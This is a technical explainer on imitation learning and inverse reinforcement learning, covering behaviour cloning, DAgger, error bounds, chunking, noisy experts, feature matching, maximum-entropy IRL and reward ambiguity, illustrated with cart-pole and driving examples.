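# Why imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning need demonstrations or labelled oracles, and when a human-specified policy can replace them

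## Policies, rewards, demonstrations and oracles

Imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, usually a person. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the expert's behaviour what the expert was trying to achieve. Both need someone who will either record themselves doing the task, often many times, or answer questions during training, such as "what would you do here?" Such people can be expensive or unavailable. Alternatively, a person can write the skill down once as rules for the learner. Whether this works depends on which part of the expert's work the rules must replace.

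### Cart-pole

A small control task called cart-pole is enough to illustrate the definitions. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the aim is to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983, and it is still a common exercise. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) set it for robotics students in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Details differ between versions, and the ones below come from *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks.

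The state describes the situation at one moment. In cart-pole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so every attempt begins with the cart near the centre and the pole almost upright. An action is something the learner can do in a state. In cart-pole, the learner must push the cart either left or right, always with the same force.

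A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. "Always push left" is a policy because it covers every state, but "push left when the pole leans left" is not, because it doesn't specify what to do when the pole leans right.

The reward is a number that the environment produces after each step. In cart-pole, the reward is +1 for every step, including the last. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards, which in this task is the number of steps the pole stayed up. The horizon is the number of steps included in the sum, at most 500 here.

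Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 1, a full cart-pole episode earns 500 and one half as long earns 250. With γ = 0.99, the two earn about 99 and 92, so a fall in the second half lowers the return much less.

### What each kind of learning takes in and gives out

Reinforcement learning takes a reward and an environment and produces a policy, ideally one with a high expected return. The learner tries actions, observes what follows, and shifts its policy towards those that earned high reward, without being told which action was right. Many algorithms also train a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Even cart-pole shows why learning from reward is slow. The step on which the pole falls earns the same +1 as every other step, so the only sign of a bad push is that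 the rewards stop some time later. Gammelli and colleagues name the large number of trials as a main weakness of methods that learn without a model of the environment, and on a real robot those trials can be too expensive to be practical.

Imitation learning produces a policy from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes it as the same decision problem with the reward removed. The demonstrations are usually pairs of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to make the expert's actions as probable as possible under the policy, by minimising −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over the recorded pairs. The approach suits skills that are easier to show than to specify; *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.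 Some methods, of which DAgger is the best known, ask the expert during training for the right action in states that the learner itself has reached. A fixed set of recordings is not enough for this, so these methods need an oracle, a person or program that will respond to a query about any state.

Inverse reinforcement learning also takes in demonstrations, but it first produces a reward function. Its aim is "to infer the objective that the expert is optimizing" (*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025). Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning might learn that the expert turned right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere in the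 city. The learner must then run reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to get a policy. This last step requires an environment to practise in (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026), whereas behaviour cloning can work from the recordings alone.

### Recordings, callable policies and written rules

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an existing policy that is available as recorded traces of its behaviour, such as trajectories, state–action pairs or videos, and one that the training program can call at any time step.

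Recorded traces are fixed once the expert is no longer available. An expert who balances a pole well keeps it close to upright, so a learner that lets the pole lean ten degrees will have few recorded examples, perhaps none, of how to recover.

A callable policy has no such gap, at least formally, because it returns an action for any state. Bolychev and colleagues have in mind policies that a computer can run but that don't perform very well, such as a delivery company's routing heuristics, a trader's profitable but coarse rules, or a controller that keeps a robot stable but wastes energy.

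An oracle is a callable policy that acts as the teacher. A human can fill this role in principle, but it is demanding in practice because the learner picks the states to ask about and the algorithm determines how many queries are needed. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) defines the expert in this kind of imitation as a black box that can be queried in any state, and notes that the expert is therefore often an algorithm rather than a human demonstrator.

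Some oracles only judge whether the learner's action was good or bad, without naming the correct action. When the only actions are pushing left and pushing right, this judgement is just as informative, because if pushing left is bad, the learner should push right. With 44 actions, a judgement of "bad" still leaves 43 to choose from.

Written rules are the third form, and the one at issue here. Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, build such rules directly into a trainable network. Their simplest example, for cart-pole, is to push left if the cart is right of centre and push right otherwise. The rule uses only one of the four numbers in the state and ignores the pole, so it is unlikely to balance the pole well. It is still a complete policy, because "otherwise" covers every state that the first condition does not.

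Rules that people write are sometimes incomplete. In their chapter on hand-written control logic, Gammelli and colleagues model a parking gate with four conditions (down, raising, up, lowering) and five signals, which makes twenty combinations. They print eight representative rules, none of which covers a car that arrives while the gate is lowering. An engineer would soon add that rule, but someone has to think of it, and the number of combinations grows quickly when a task has more than a handful of conditions.

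Once someone has written the rules as code, they are a callable policy that can provide demonstrations and oracle labels with little extra work. The program can play cart-pole by itself and record up to 500 state–action pairs per episode, for any number of episodes. It can also return an action for any state a learner reaches. Learning a callable policy from recordings, which is the task of behaviour cloning, is harder, and the copy will contain errors.

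However, a person can write the rules only if they understand what the numbers in the state mean. The condition "right of centre" is easy to check when the state includes the cart's position, but checking it from a camera image is a research problem. Silva and Gombolay therefore restrict their method to states with meaningful components, and also to tasks with a discrete list of actions.

### The claim, and three things "replace" can mean

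Silva and Gombolay wanted a better way to warm-start reinforcement learning, which means beginning it from prior knowledge instead of random behaviour. Earlier work had used imitation for this, but they object that imitation methods "require large labeled datasets" or "an oracle to label data" before reinforcement learning can begin. The dataset may not exist for a new task, and they think an oracle is "rarely feasible" for a hard one. They argue that a person can often state a policy directly instead, as "a high-level series of if-then checks" for the situations that matter most.

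The claim that imitation learning needs large labelled datasets is too strong, though it does need recordings of an expert's behaviour. Silva and Gombolay cite *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2018) for the claim, but the method in that paper learns from sequences of expert states with no action labels. It guesses at a set of hidden actions that would explain how one state led to the next, then takes a limited number of steps in the environment to match the guesses to the real controls. On cart-pole, one of the test tasks, the learner came to perform as well as the expert.

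For the oracle, Silva and Gombolay cite Cheng and colleagues, whose method, LOKI, imitates a teacher for a while and then switches to reinforcement learning. That teacher can be a hard-coded program. When Silva and Gombolay ran LOKI as a comparison, they used as its teacher the same hand-written heuristic from which their own network started. Written rules can therefore serve as an oracle, and the two systems in that experiment differed in how they used them.

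This is why it helps to ask, whenever someone proposes to replace demonstrations with a written policy, what the policy is going to supply.

A human-specified policy can generate training data if a computer runs its rules and records the resulting behaviour, which a learner then copies by behaviour cloning. Nobody has to collect demonstrations from a person, but the learner imitates the rules, including their faults, rather than the person who wrote them. Using the rules this way is even stranger for inverse reinforcement learning, because the inferred reward would fit the rules' behaviour and might leave out their author's goal. For example, a reward inferred from recordings of the cart-position rule would favour keeping the cart near the middle of the track, and there is no reason to think it would depend on the pole.

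A human-specified policy can label each state the learner reaches with the action the policy would take there. These labels are always available, but they can be poor because the policy returns an action even in states its author never considered. Cheng and colleagues show that a learner trained this way can in general do no better than a one-step improvement on its teacher. Even that improvement requires more than copying. Methods that surpass a weak teacher also use the cost of actions, which is reward with the sign reversed.

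A human-specified policy can also serve as the learner's starting point. The learner then follows the written policy from the first step, without copying a teacher, and reinforcement learning changes the policy from there. Silva and Gombolay use "replace" in this sense, and their results suggest that using rules as a starting point rather than as a teacher affects performance. In the full game of StarCraft II, a complex strategy game, the LOKI agent had not won a match after 5,000 episodes with the rules as its teacher, while the network that began from the same rules was winning. The two agents also had different network designs, so the gap is not purely an effect of how each used the rules.

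The rules do not produce a reward in any of these uses. Gammelli and colleagues make a related point about hand-written control logic in general, which specifies what to do but includes no measure of whether one action is better than another. This hardly matters in cart-pole, where the environment gives a +1 reward regardless, but it matters a good deal for the wet cup. People use demonstrations partly because rewards are hard to design and learners exploit badly designed ones. Someone who turned to imitation for that reason can still use written rules as data or as labels, and the resulting policy will be roughly as good as the rules. Improving on it by reinforcement learning requires a reward, which someone will also have to write.

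## What imitation learning needs from an expert

An imitation learner never observes a reward, so the expert's actions are its only signal. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) still judge the learner by how close its expected total reward comes to the expert's.

Without expert demonstrations, imitation learning cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. The behaviour cloning loss, −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), has no terms, so it is zero for every policy. A policy that always pushes the cart left scores as well as one that balances the pole for 500 steps. Reinforcement learning can start from random behaviour because even a bad action earns some reward, which the learner can compare with others.

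Foster and colleagues allow any policy to be the expert, so hand-written rules qualify even if they perform poorly. Because the learner's loss is defined as the expert's expected return minus the learner's, a perfect copy of poor rules has a loss of zero.

### How small errors compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Imitation breaks this assumption, because the learner's own actions determine which states it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors therefore compound, and that the worst-case loss of behaviour cloning grows with the square of the horizon.

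The argument is short. Suppose that a step can cost the learner at most one point, that an episode has H steps, and that the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step, measured in the states the expert visits. Start the learner and the expert from the same state. Until they first disagree, they follow the same path, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. Afterwards the learner may be in a state that no recording covers. In the worst case it loses a point on every remaining step, and there are at most H of those. Adding up over all steps gives

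extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ · H = H²ε.

With a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.001 per step, this comes to a loss of 10 points out of 100. If the errors are spread evenly across the episode, the loss is nearer 5, because later errors affect fewer steps. A learner can still lose the full 10 if it makes a mistake that ruins the whole episode on the first step of every tenth episode and makes no other mistakes.

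Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derived a smaller bound for a learner whose error rate is low in the states that it visits itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine an episode in which the learner controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step. It takes H such moves to get from an episode controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner, so

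extra cost ≤ uHε.

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1 points instead of 10.

The comparison makes the linear bound look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the linear bound measures ε in the learner's own states, including those its mistakes lead to, where an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve than in the expert's states. Second, u can be as large as H. In cart-pole, a good expert can recover from a wrong push without losing any points while the pole is almost upright, but a wrong push just short of 12 degrees can end the episode and lose every remaining point. If u is 100, the linear bound is also 10.

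### DAgger, round by round

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for getting a low error rate in the states the learner itself visits. On cart-pole, it would run as follows.

In the first round, the expert plays some episodes and the learner trains on the recordings, which is plain behaviour cloning. In the second round, the learner plays and lets the pole lean further than the expert ever did. The program stores every state the learner visits, and the expert labels each one with the action they would have taken there. The learner then trains again on all the state-action pairs, old and new. Later rounds repeat this with the newly trained learner, which makes different mistakes. At the end, the procedure returns the policy that did best in validation.

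In early rounds, the expert can optionally keep control for a random fraction of the steps, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. That fraction has to shrink towards zero over later rounds.

In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH. The ε in the guarantee is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. A learner too simple to fit the expert's labels therefore keeps a high error however many rounds it runs.

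The oracle must name an action, not just judge one, for every state the learner reaches, including states that a competent expert would have avoided. From the second round on, its answers normally have no effect on what happens next. Ross and colleagues used a human oracle for Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with about 1,000 images per lap and one lap per round. Over 20 rounds, the person would supply about 20,000 steering values, most of them while the kart was not responding to their steering.

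After 15 rounds of this method, the kart no longer fell off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover.

In a second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and each of 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled states. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck right up against one, a position absent from its training data. DAgger's player also got stuck there in early rounds, but the expert labelled those positions with the action it would take, and the player learned to get out.

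Some variants require less from the expert. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used a form of human-gated DAgger on a simulated furniture-assembly task. They looked only at failed attempts, marked when an expert should have stepped in, reset the simulation to that moment and recorded a correction from there. Each round added 40 corrections. The expert controls the robot, which is more natural than labelling the policy's mistakes, but must still be available after training has begun.

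### When recordings are enough

The early bounds suggest that long tasks need an oracle. Foster and colleagues showed that this is too broad a conclusion.

The quadratic bound multiplies the error rate by the horizon twice, because an error can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps that follow. But the loss also depends on how errors cluster, which the average error rate doesn't measure. The loss is at most R·ρ, where R is the largest possible return and ρ is the probability that an episode contains any disagreement with the expert. Suppose each episode has 100 steps and R is 100 points. A learner that makes one mistake in every tenth episode has an error rate of 0.001 and could lose 10 points on average. A learner that gets all 100 steps wrong in one episode out of a thousand has the same error rate, but it can lose at most 0.1 points on average because its other 999 episodes match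 the expert's exactly.

The usual behaviour cloning loss, known as log loss, controls ρ directly. The probability of a whole recording under a policy is the product of the probabilities of its actions, times factors that depend only on the environment. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the learner's episodes, taken as wholes, can differ from the expert's. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

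J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here J(π*) and J(π̂) are the expected returns of the expert and the learner, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of recordings. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 1,400 recordings guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return. Constants in bounds like this are usually loose, but the number of recordings is the same for episodes of 100 steps and of 10,000 because the bound does not depend on the horizon.

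In cart-pole, every step earns a point, so the maximum total reward, R, grows linearly with the horizon, and so does the loss. Foster and colleagues also prove that no imitation method can improve on this linear growth in general, even if it can query the expert and a single wrong action never loses more than one point.

Their experiments mostly agree. They trained imitators with the expert's network design on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. After they rescaled the rewards, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss. The loss did rise with length on a third task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, but the expert network also had to become more complex to handle longer strings, so the learner had more to copy.

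The result rests on three conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy.
- It must use one policy, or at least shared parameters, throughout the episode. If it learns a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon, the quadratic penalty returns for tasks like cart-pole, and DAgger can do better than cloning.
- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert randomises, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, and a task with a reward at every step can need a number that grows with H². Foster and colleagues show that queries do not remove this cost in general either.

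The kart experiment probably failed the first condition, because its learner was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and could hardly reproduce a human driver. The learner was also trained on squared error rather than log loss. So its failure to improve with more laps does not contradict the newer theory.

Even when all three conditions hold, an oracle can help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which the learner can identify the expert by querying the oracle in a state that the expert never enters. Recordings never include that state, and DAgger isn't designed to seek it out, but a learner that deliberately goes there and queries the oracle can identify the expert almost at once. They describe the example as somewhat contrived.

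A hand-written program meets these conditions more easily than a person does. It gives the same answer to the same input unless it includes randomness, and a small decision tree or network can usually represent a short list of if-then checks. Recordings of the program's behavior are therefore often enough to train a learner to imitate it.

### Continuous actions

So far an error has meant any disagreement with the expert, which makes sense if the choice is between left and right. But if the action is a steering angle, a learner that outputs 0.31 where the expert steered 0.30 has made an error. It will make one on nearly every step, so ρ will be close to 1 and the bound R·ρ will be useless.

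Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured errors by their size instead and found much worse results for cloning. They proved that on some tasks the learner's error when it acts on its own is exponentially larger, as a function of the horizon, than its error on the expert's data. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

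This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to determine which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well will destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors will then compound.

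"Simple" here means smooth, based only on the current state, and either deterministic or with noise that doesn't depend on the state. For simple policies, the result covers any method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice in the environment. The result describes the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more complicated policies can avoid the problem in their example, as can plain cloning if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. But if the system is unstable when left alone, they prove that in the worst case no algorithm and no form of policy can succeed from ordinary expert recordings.

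In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two remedies that roboticists already use, neither of which requires repeated queries.

In action chunking, the learner observes the system once, predicts several actions, and carries them out before observing again. This works for stable systems because the learner cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so it cannot amplify them, and the system has time to damp them. The chunks can be short, since the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. However, the learner must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first does not give the same protection.

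For unstable systems, the remedy is to add random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the motors, while recording the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. Some recordings should stay free of noise, because the noisy ones drift from the expert's normal path and a learner trained only on them drifts too. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds, such as DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because the half-trained learner produced poor episodes for the expert to label.

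Cart-pole with an adjustable force would count as an unstable system, since the pole falls if nobody acts. Long chunks of actions would be risky there, and cloning would work much better from recordings of an expert handling random pushes than from recordings of undisturbed balancing.

### Experts who see or remember more than the learner

A person demonstrating a task to a robot can look around the room, while the robot may have only one camera. The learner then cannot represent the expert's policy, because that policy depends on information the learner lacks. Researchers call this misspecification, and it brings back the horizon problem.

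*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation learning on simulated walking figures. The experts knew the exact state of the simulation, while the learners had only the last three observations. As the horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, the loss from behaviour cloning grew strongly, even after rewards were rescaled to remove the effect of longer episodes. DAgger's loss grew less, probably because the learner had seen how to recover. Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon had little effect in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert, may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of data.

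An oracle cannot supply the missing information. In a theoretical example from the same paper, each observation has a small chance of being misleading, and the state changes so randomly that earlier observations do not help. The learner sometimes has to guess, and however many labels it receives, the chance that its episode departs from the expert's grows in proportion to the horizon until it levels off. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the figures' motors, ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the reward and no expert, outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels.

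The expert can sometimes adapt to the learner's limits. Song and colleagues found that an expert trained with more motor noise than the real task has could be a better teacher than one trained for the task itself. Such an expert tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the learner confuses them.

Demonstrations are also harder to imitate when the expert relies on memory that the learner lacks. Human demonstrators pause, plan and keep track of what they have already tried, but many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. Zeng and colleagues compared human demonstrations of the furniture task with demonstrations by a script whose actions depended only on the current and previous state. A learner trained on 200 human demonstrations did best when it carried out about six actions between observations, while one trained on the same amount of data from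 the script did best with a new observation after every action. When they added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, carrying out several actions between observations helped again.

This complicates the claim that chunking reduces compounding error. With only 100 recordings, even the learner trained on the memoryless script did better with chunks of four actions, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. With 200 or more recordings, Zeng and colleagues found that the expert's memory mattered much more.

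Corrections collected through human-gated DAgger did not solve the memory problem either. Three rounds fixed basic failures such as missed insertions, but the learner still got stuck lining up the table leg again and again. The corrections came from an expert with the same hidden memory, so they contained the same ambiguity. Giving the learner a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 recordings from the script with added memory, learners that saw 12 to 20 frames and took a new observation after fewer than four actions succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame learner.

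One advantage of a written policy as a demonstrator is that its author can restrict it to information the learner will have, which a person cannot reliably do with their own behaviour.

### Experts who slip

The guarantees for behavior cloning compare the learner with the expert's recorded behavior, including any slips. Often, however, the aim is to match the expert's intended actions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models slips by assuming that at each step the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from some noise distribution.

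Their bound for learning from recordings is the clean-expert bound multiplied by

(1 + ηκ)(1 − η)^−(H+2),

where κ limits how likely a slip is to produce an action that the policies under comparison would also take. For deterministic policies, κ can be set to 1. If the expert slips on 5% of steps and the task lasts 100 steps, the main term is 0.95^−102, or about 187, and the first bracket adds another 5%. The learner may therefore need about 197 times as many recordings for the same guarantee.

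If an expert has a 5% chance of slipping at each step, only about one in 169 recordings will get through 100 steps without a slip. If an early slip leads to an entirely different situation, the other 168 contain little about how to finish the task properly.

The factor of 197 is an upper limit. The worst example that Sriraman and colleagues construct gives a factor of about 9 for the same numbers, ignoring constants. But both figures grow exponentially with the number of steps. At 200 steps, the worst example gives about 1,500 and the upper limit is about 33,000. With a slip rate of 1% over 100 steps, the upper limit is only about 2.8. The factor starts to become large when the slip rate times the number of steps reaches about 1, which is when the expert is likely to slip at least once per episode.

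Queries avoid the exponential growth, even if the oracle slips just as often. An expert's slip during a recording changes everything that comes after it, whereas an oracle's slip during labelling produces one bad label and the episode continues under the learner's control. If the learner's error is measured in the states it visits itself, the factor for 5% noise is about 1.16 at any horizon. Reducing that error still takes more data on longer tasks. The number of rounds that Sriraman and colleagues' general algorithm needs grows with the square of the horizon, and the algorithm must know the slip rate and the noise distribution in advance. For deterministic experts, they give another algorithm that needs neither and does not depend on the horizon, provided the slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action.

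One experiment tested the idea on a small language model that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate steps. When the expert made no mistakes, behaviour cloning learned fastest. When the expert instead slipped on 20% of symbols and wrote only random symbols after its first slip, cloning learned nothing. Neither did two standard forms of on-policy distillation, in which a language model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output. Two versions based on the new theory reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that their learners always wrote the symbol to which they gave the highest probability, while the standard ones sampled symbols according to their probabilities. An oracle is less useful if the learner's own episodes contain many random errors.

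### Checklist: recordings or a live oracle

More than one row may apply to a task. If so, the most demanding one decides.

| Situation | Recordings | Live oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, a consistent expert, and a learner with the same information that can represent the expert's policy | Enough, with log loss | Little to gain in most cases |
| Continuous actions in a system that settles when left alone | Usually enough if the learner acts in chunks | Not needed |
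| Continuous actions in a system that runs out of control when left alone | Enough if some include noise added to the expert's commands | An alternative to adding noise |
| A learner too simple to represent the expert | More of them may not help | Helps if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes; a more capable learner may be a better fix |
| An expert who sees or remembers more than the learner | Loss can grow with the horizon | Helps with recovery only; give the learner the missing information or memory first |
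| An expert who slips, with slip rate × steps well below 1 | Enough if the other conditions hold | Little to gain |
| An expert who slips, with slip rate × steps around 1 or more | The number needed can grow exponentially with the horizon | Needed for long tasks, though the oracle may slip too |

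## What inverse reinforcement learning needs from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is useful because people can often do a task without being able to say how they balance its aims. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a driver weighs speed, following distance, pedestrians and lane changes. They write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify how much weight to give each one.

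### Matching the expert's features

Their method needs a person to list the features that might matter, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. Each feature φᵢ(s) is a number between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), and that the absolute values of the unknown weights add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals it collects on average:

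μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π). If two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner can equal the expert without finding out what the expert wanted. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
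3. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. These weights are the proposed reward.
4. Stop if the margin is at most ε.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the proposed reward, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

Suppose the first proposal rewards only driving in the right-hand lane. The best policy under that reward stays in the lane and runs into slower cars. It collides far more often than the expert, so the next proposal will probably penalise collisions.

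When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert's return under the true reward, but which one depends on the unknown weights. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each episode.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy by inspection. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right-hand lane and 20% in the middle lane, and the chosen policy spent 60% and 23%. They judged the imitation by eye because they had no true reward to score it against.

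### How many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within ε of the expert's return if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. The driving task had 15. With γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100, so ε = 10 allows a loss of a tenth of it. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 3,000 × ln 600, or about 19,200 demonstrations. They used one per style.

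The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but its proof is conservative in several ways. It allows each feature's total to vary between zero and its maximum from one recording to the next, whereas a consistent expert varies much less. Averaging over the 1,200 steps in a two-minute drive also removes much of the random variation. The factor k in front of the logarithm comes from bounding the combined error over all features, but because the weights add up to at most 1, bounding the largest error on any single feature would be enough. A method that matched features this way would need only about 1,300 demonstrations for the same guarantee.

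The guarantee also covers every possible set of weights, but a learner can often behave well with approximate ones. In a second experiment, on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for the same tolerance. The inverse method approached the expert's performance with only a few, far fewer than the simple imitation methods needed. One of those methods was a weak competitor because it acted at random in any state missing from the demonstrations. The inverse method also had an exact model of the grid, so it did not have to learn the effects of actions from the expert.

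### The maximum-entropy version

Many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have predictable effects, the probability of a path ζ is

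P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) adds up the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Training adjusts θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. If taxi drivers make 0.3 hard left turns per trip and the model predicts 0.8, the next update lowers the weight on hard left turns. Predicting the counts takes a backward pass through the environment to compute the probability of each action, and a forward pass to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

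Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described roads and turns with 22 features, trained on a fifth of the usable trips (roughly 1,850) and tested on the other 7,403. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The inferred reward therefore captured something about drivers' preferences beyond saving time, though travel time alone predicted most of the distance.

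### Demonstrations, rationality and an environment

Besides demonstrations and features, both methods need an assumption about how well the expert pursues the reward. The same behaviour can imply different rewards under different assumptions. Suppose a driver takes route A on 73% of days and route B on 27%. If the driver is optimal, the two routes must be equally good, because an optimal driver would never take a worse one. Under the maximum-entropy model, A is better by ln(73/27), or about one point of reward. If we know only that the driver loses at most half a point per trip on average, A could be up to 1.9 points better than B or up to 0.7 points worse.

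The third input is an environment to solve the task in. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a major drawback of most of these algorithms is that they solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. But the learner gets to practise in the states its own actions lead to, which behaviour cloning does not allow.

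More demonstrations cannot always replace practice in the environment. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers learners that see the features of the expert's behaviour but not the actions. Even with unlimited expert data, the number of practice steps such a learner needs grows with 1/ε² in the worst case.

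### Why demonstrations never settle the reward

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal. If the only requirement is that the expert be optimal, then no number of demonstrations can rule out a zero reward. Demonstrations also cannot distinguish a reward from its double, because both have the same optimal policies.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. With no discounting, for example, a driver could gain ten points for entering a motorway and lose ten for leaving it. Every trip that starts and ends on ordinary roads has the same total reward as before, so the best route stays the same. But someone who read the new reward step by step would conclude that the driver likes entering motorways and dislikes leaving them.

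*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, points out that adding a constant to every reward is sure to leave the best policy unchanged only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In cart-pole, subtracting 2 from each reward turns +1 into −1, so the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible.

The maximum-entropy assumption removes some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero now implies that all paths are equally likely, which the recordings can contradict. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, when the dynamics and discount factor are known, expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identifiability results of this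 kind to continuous states and actions.

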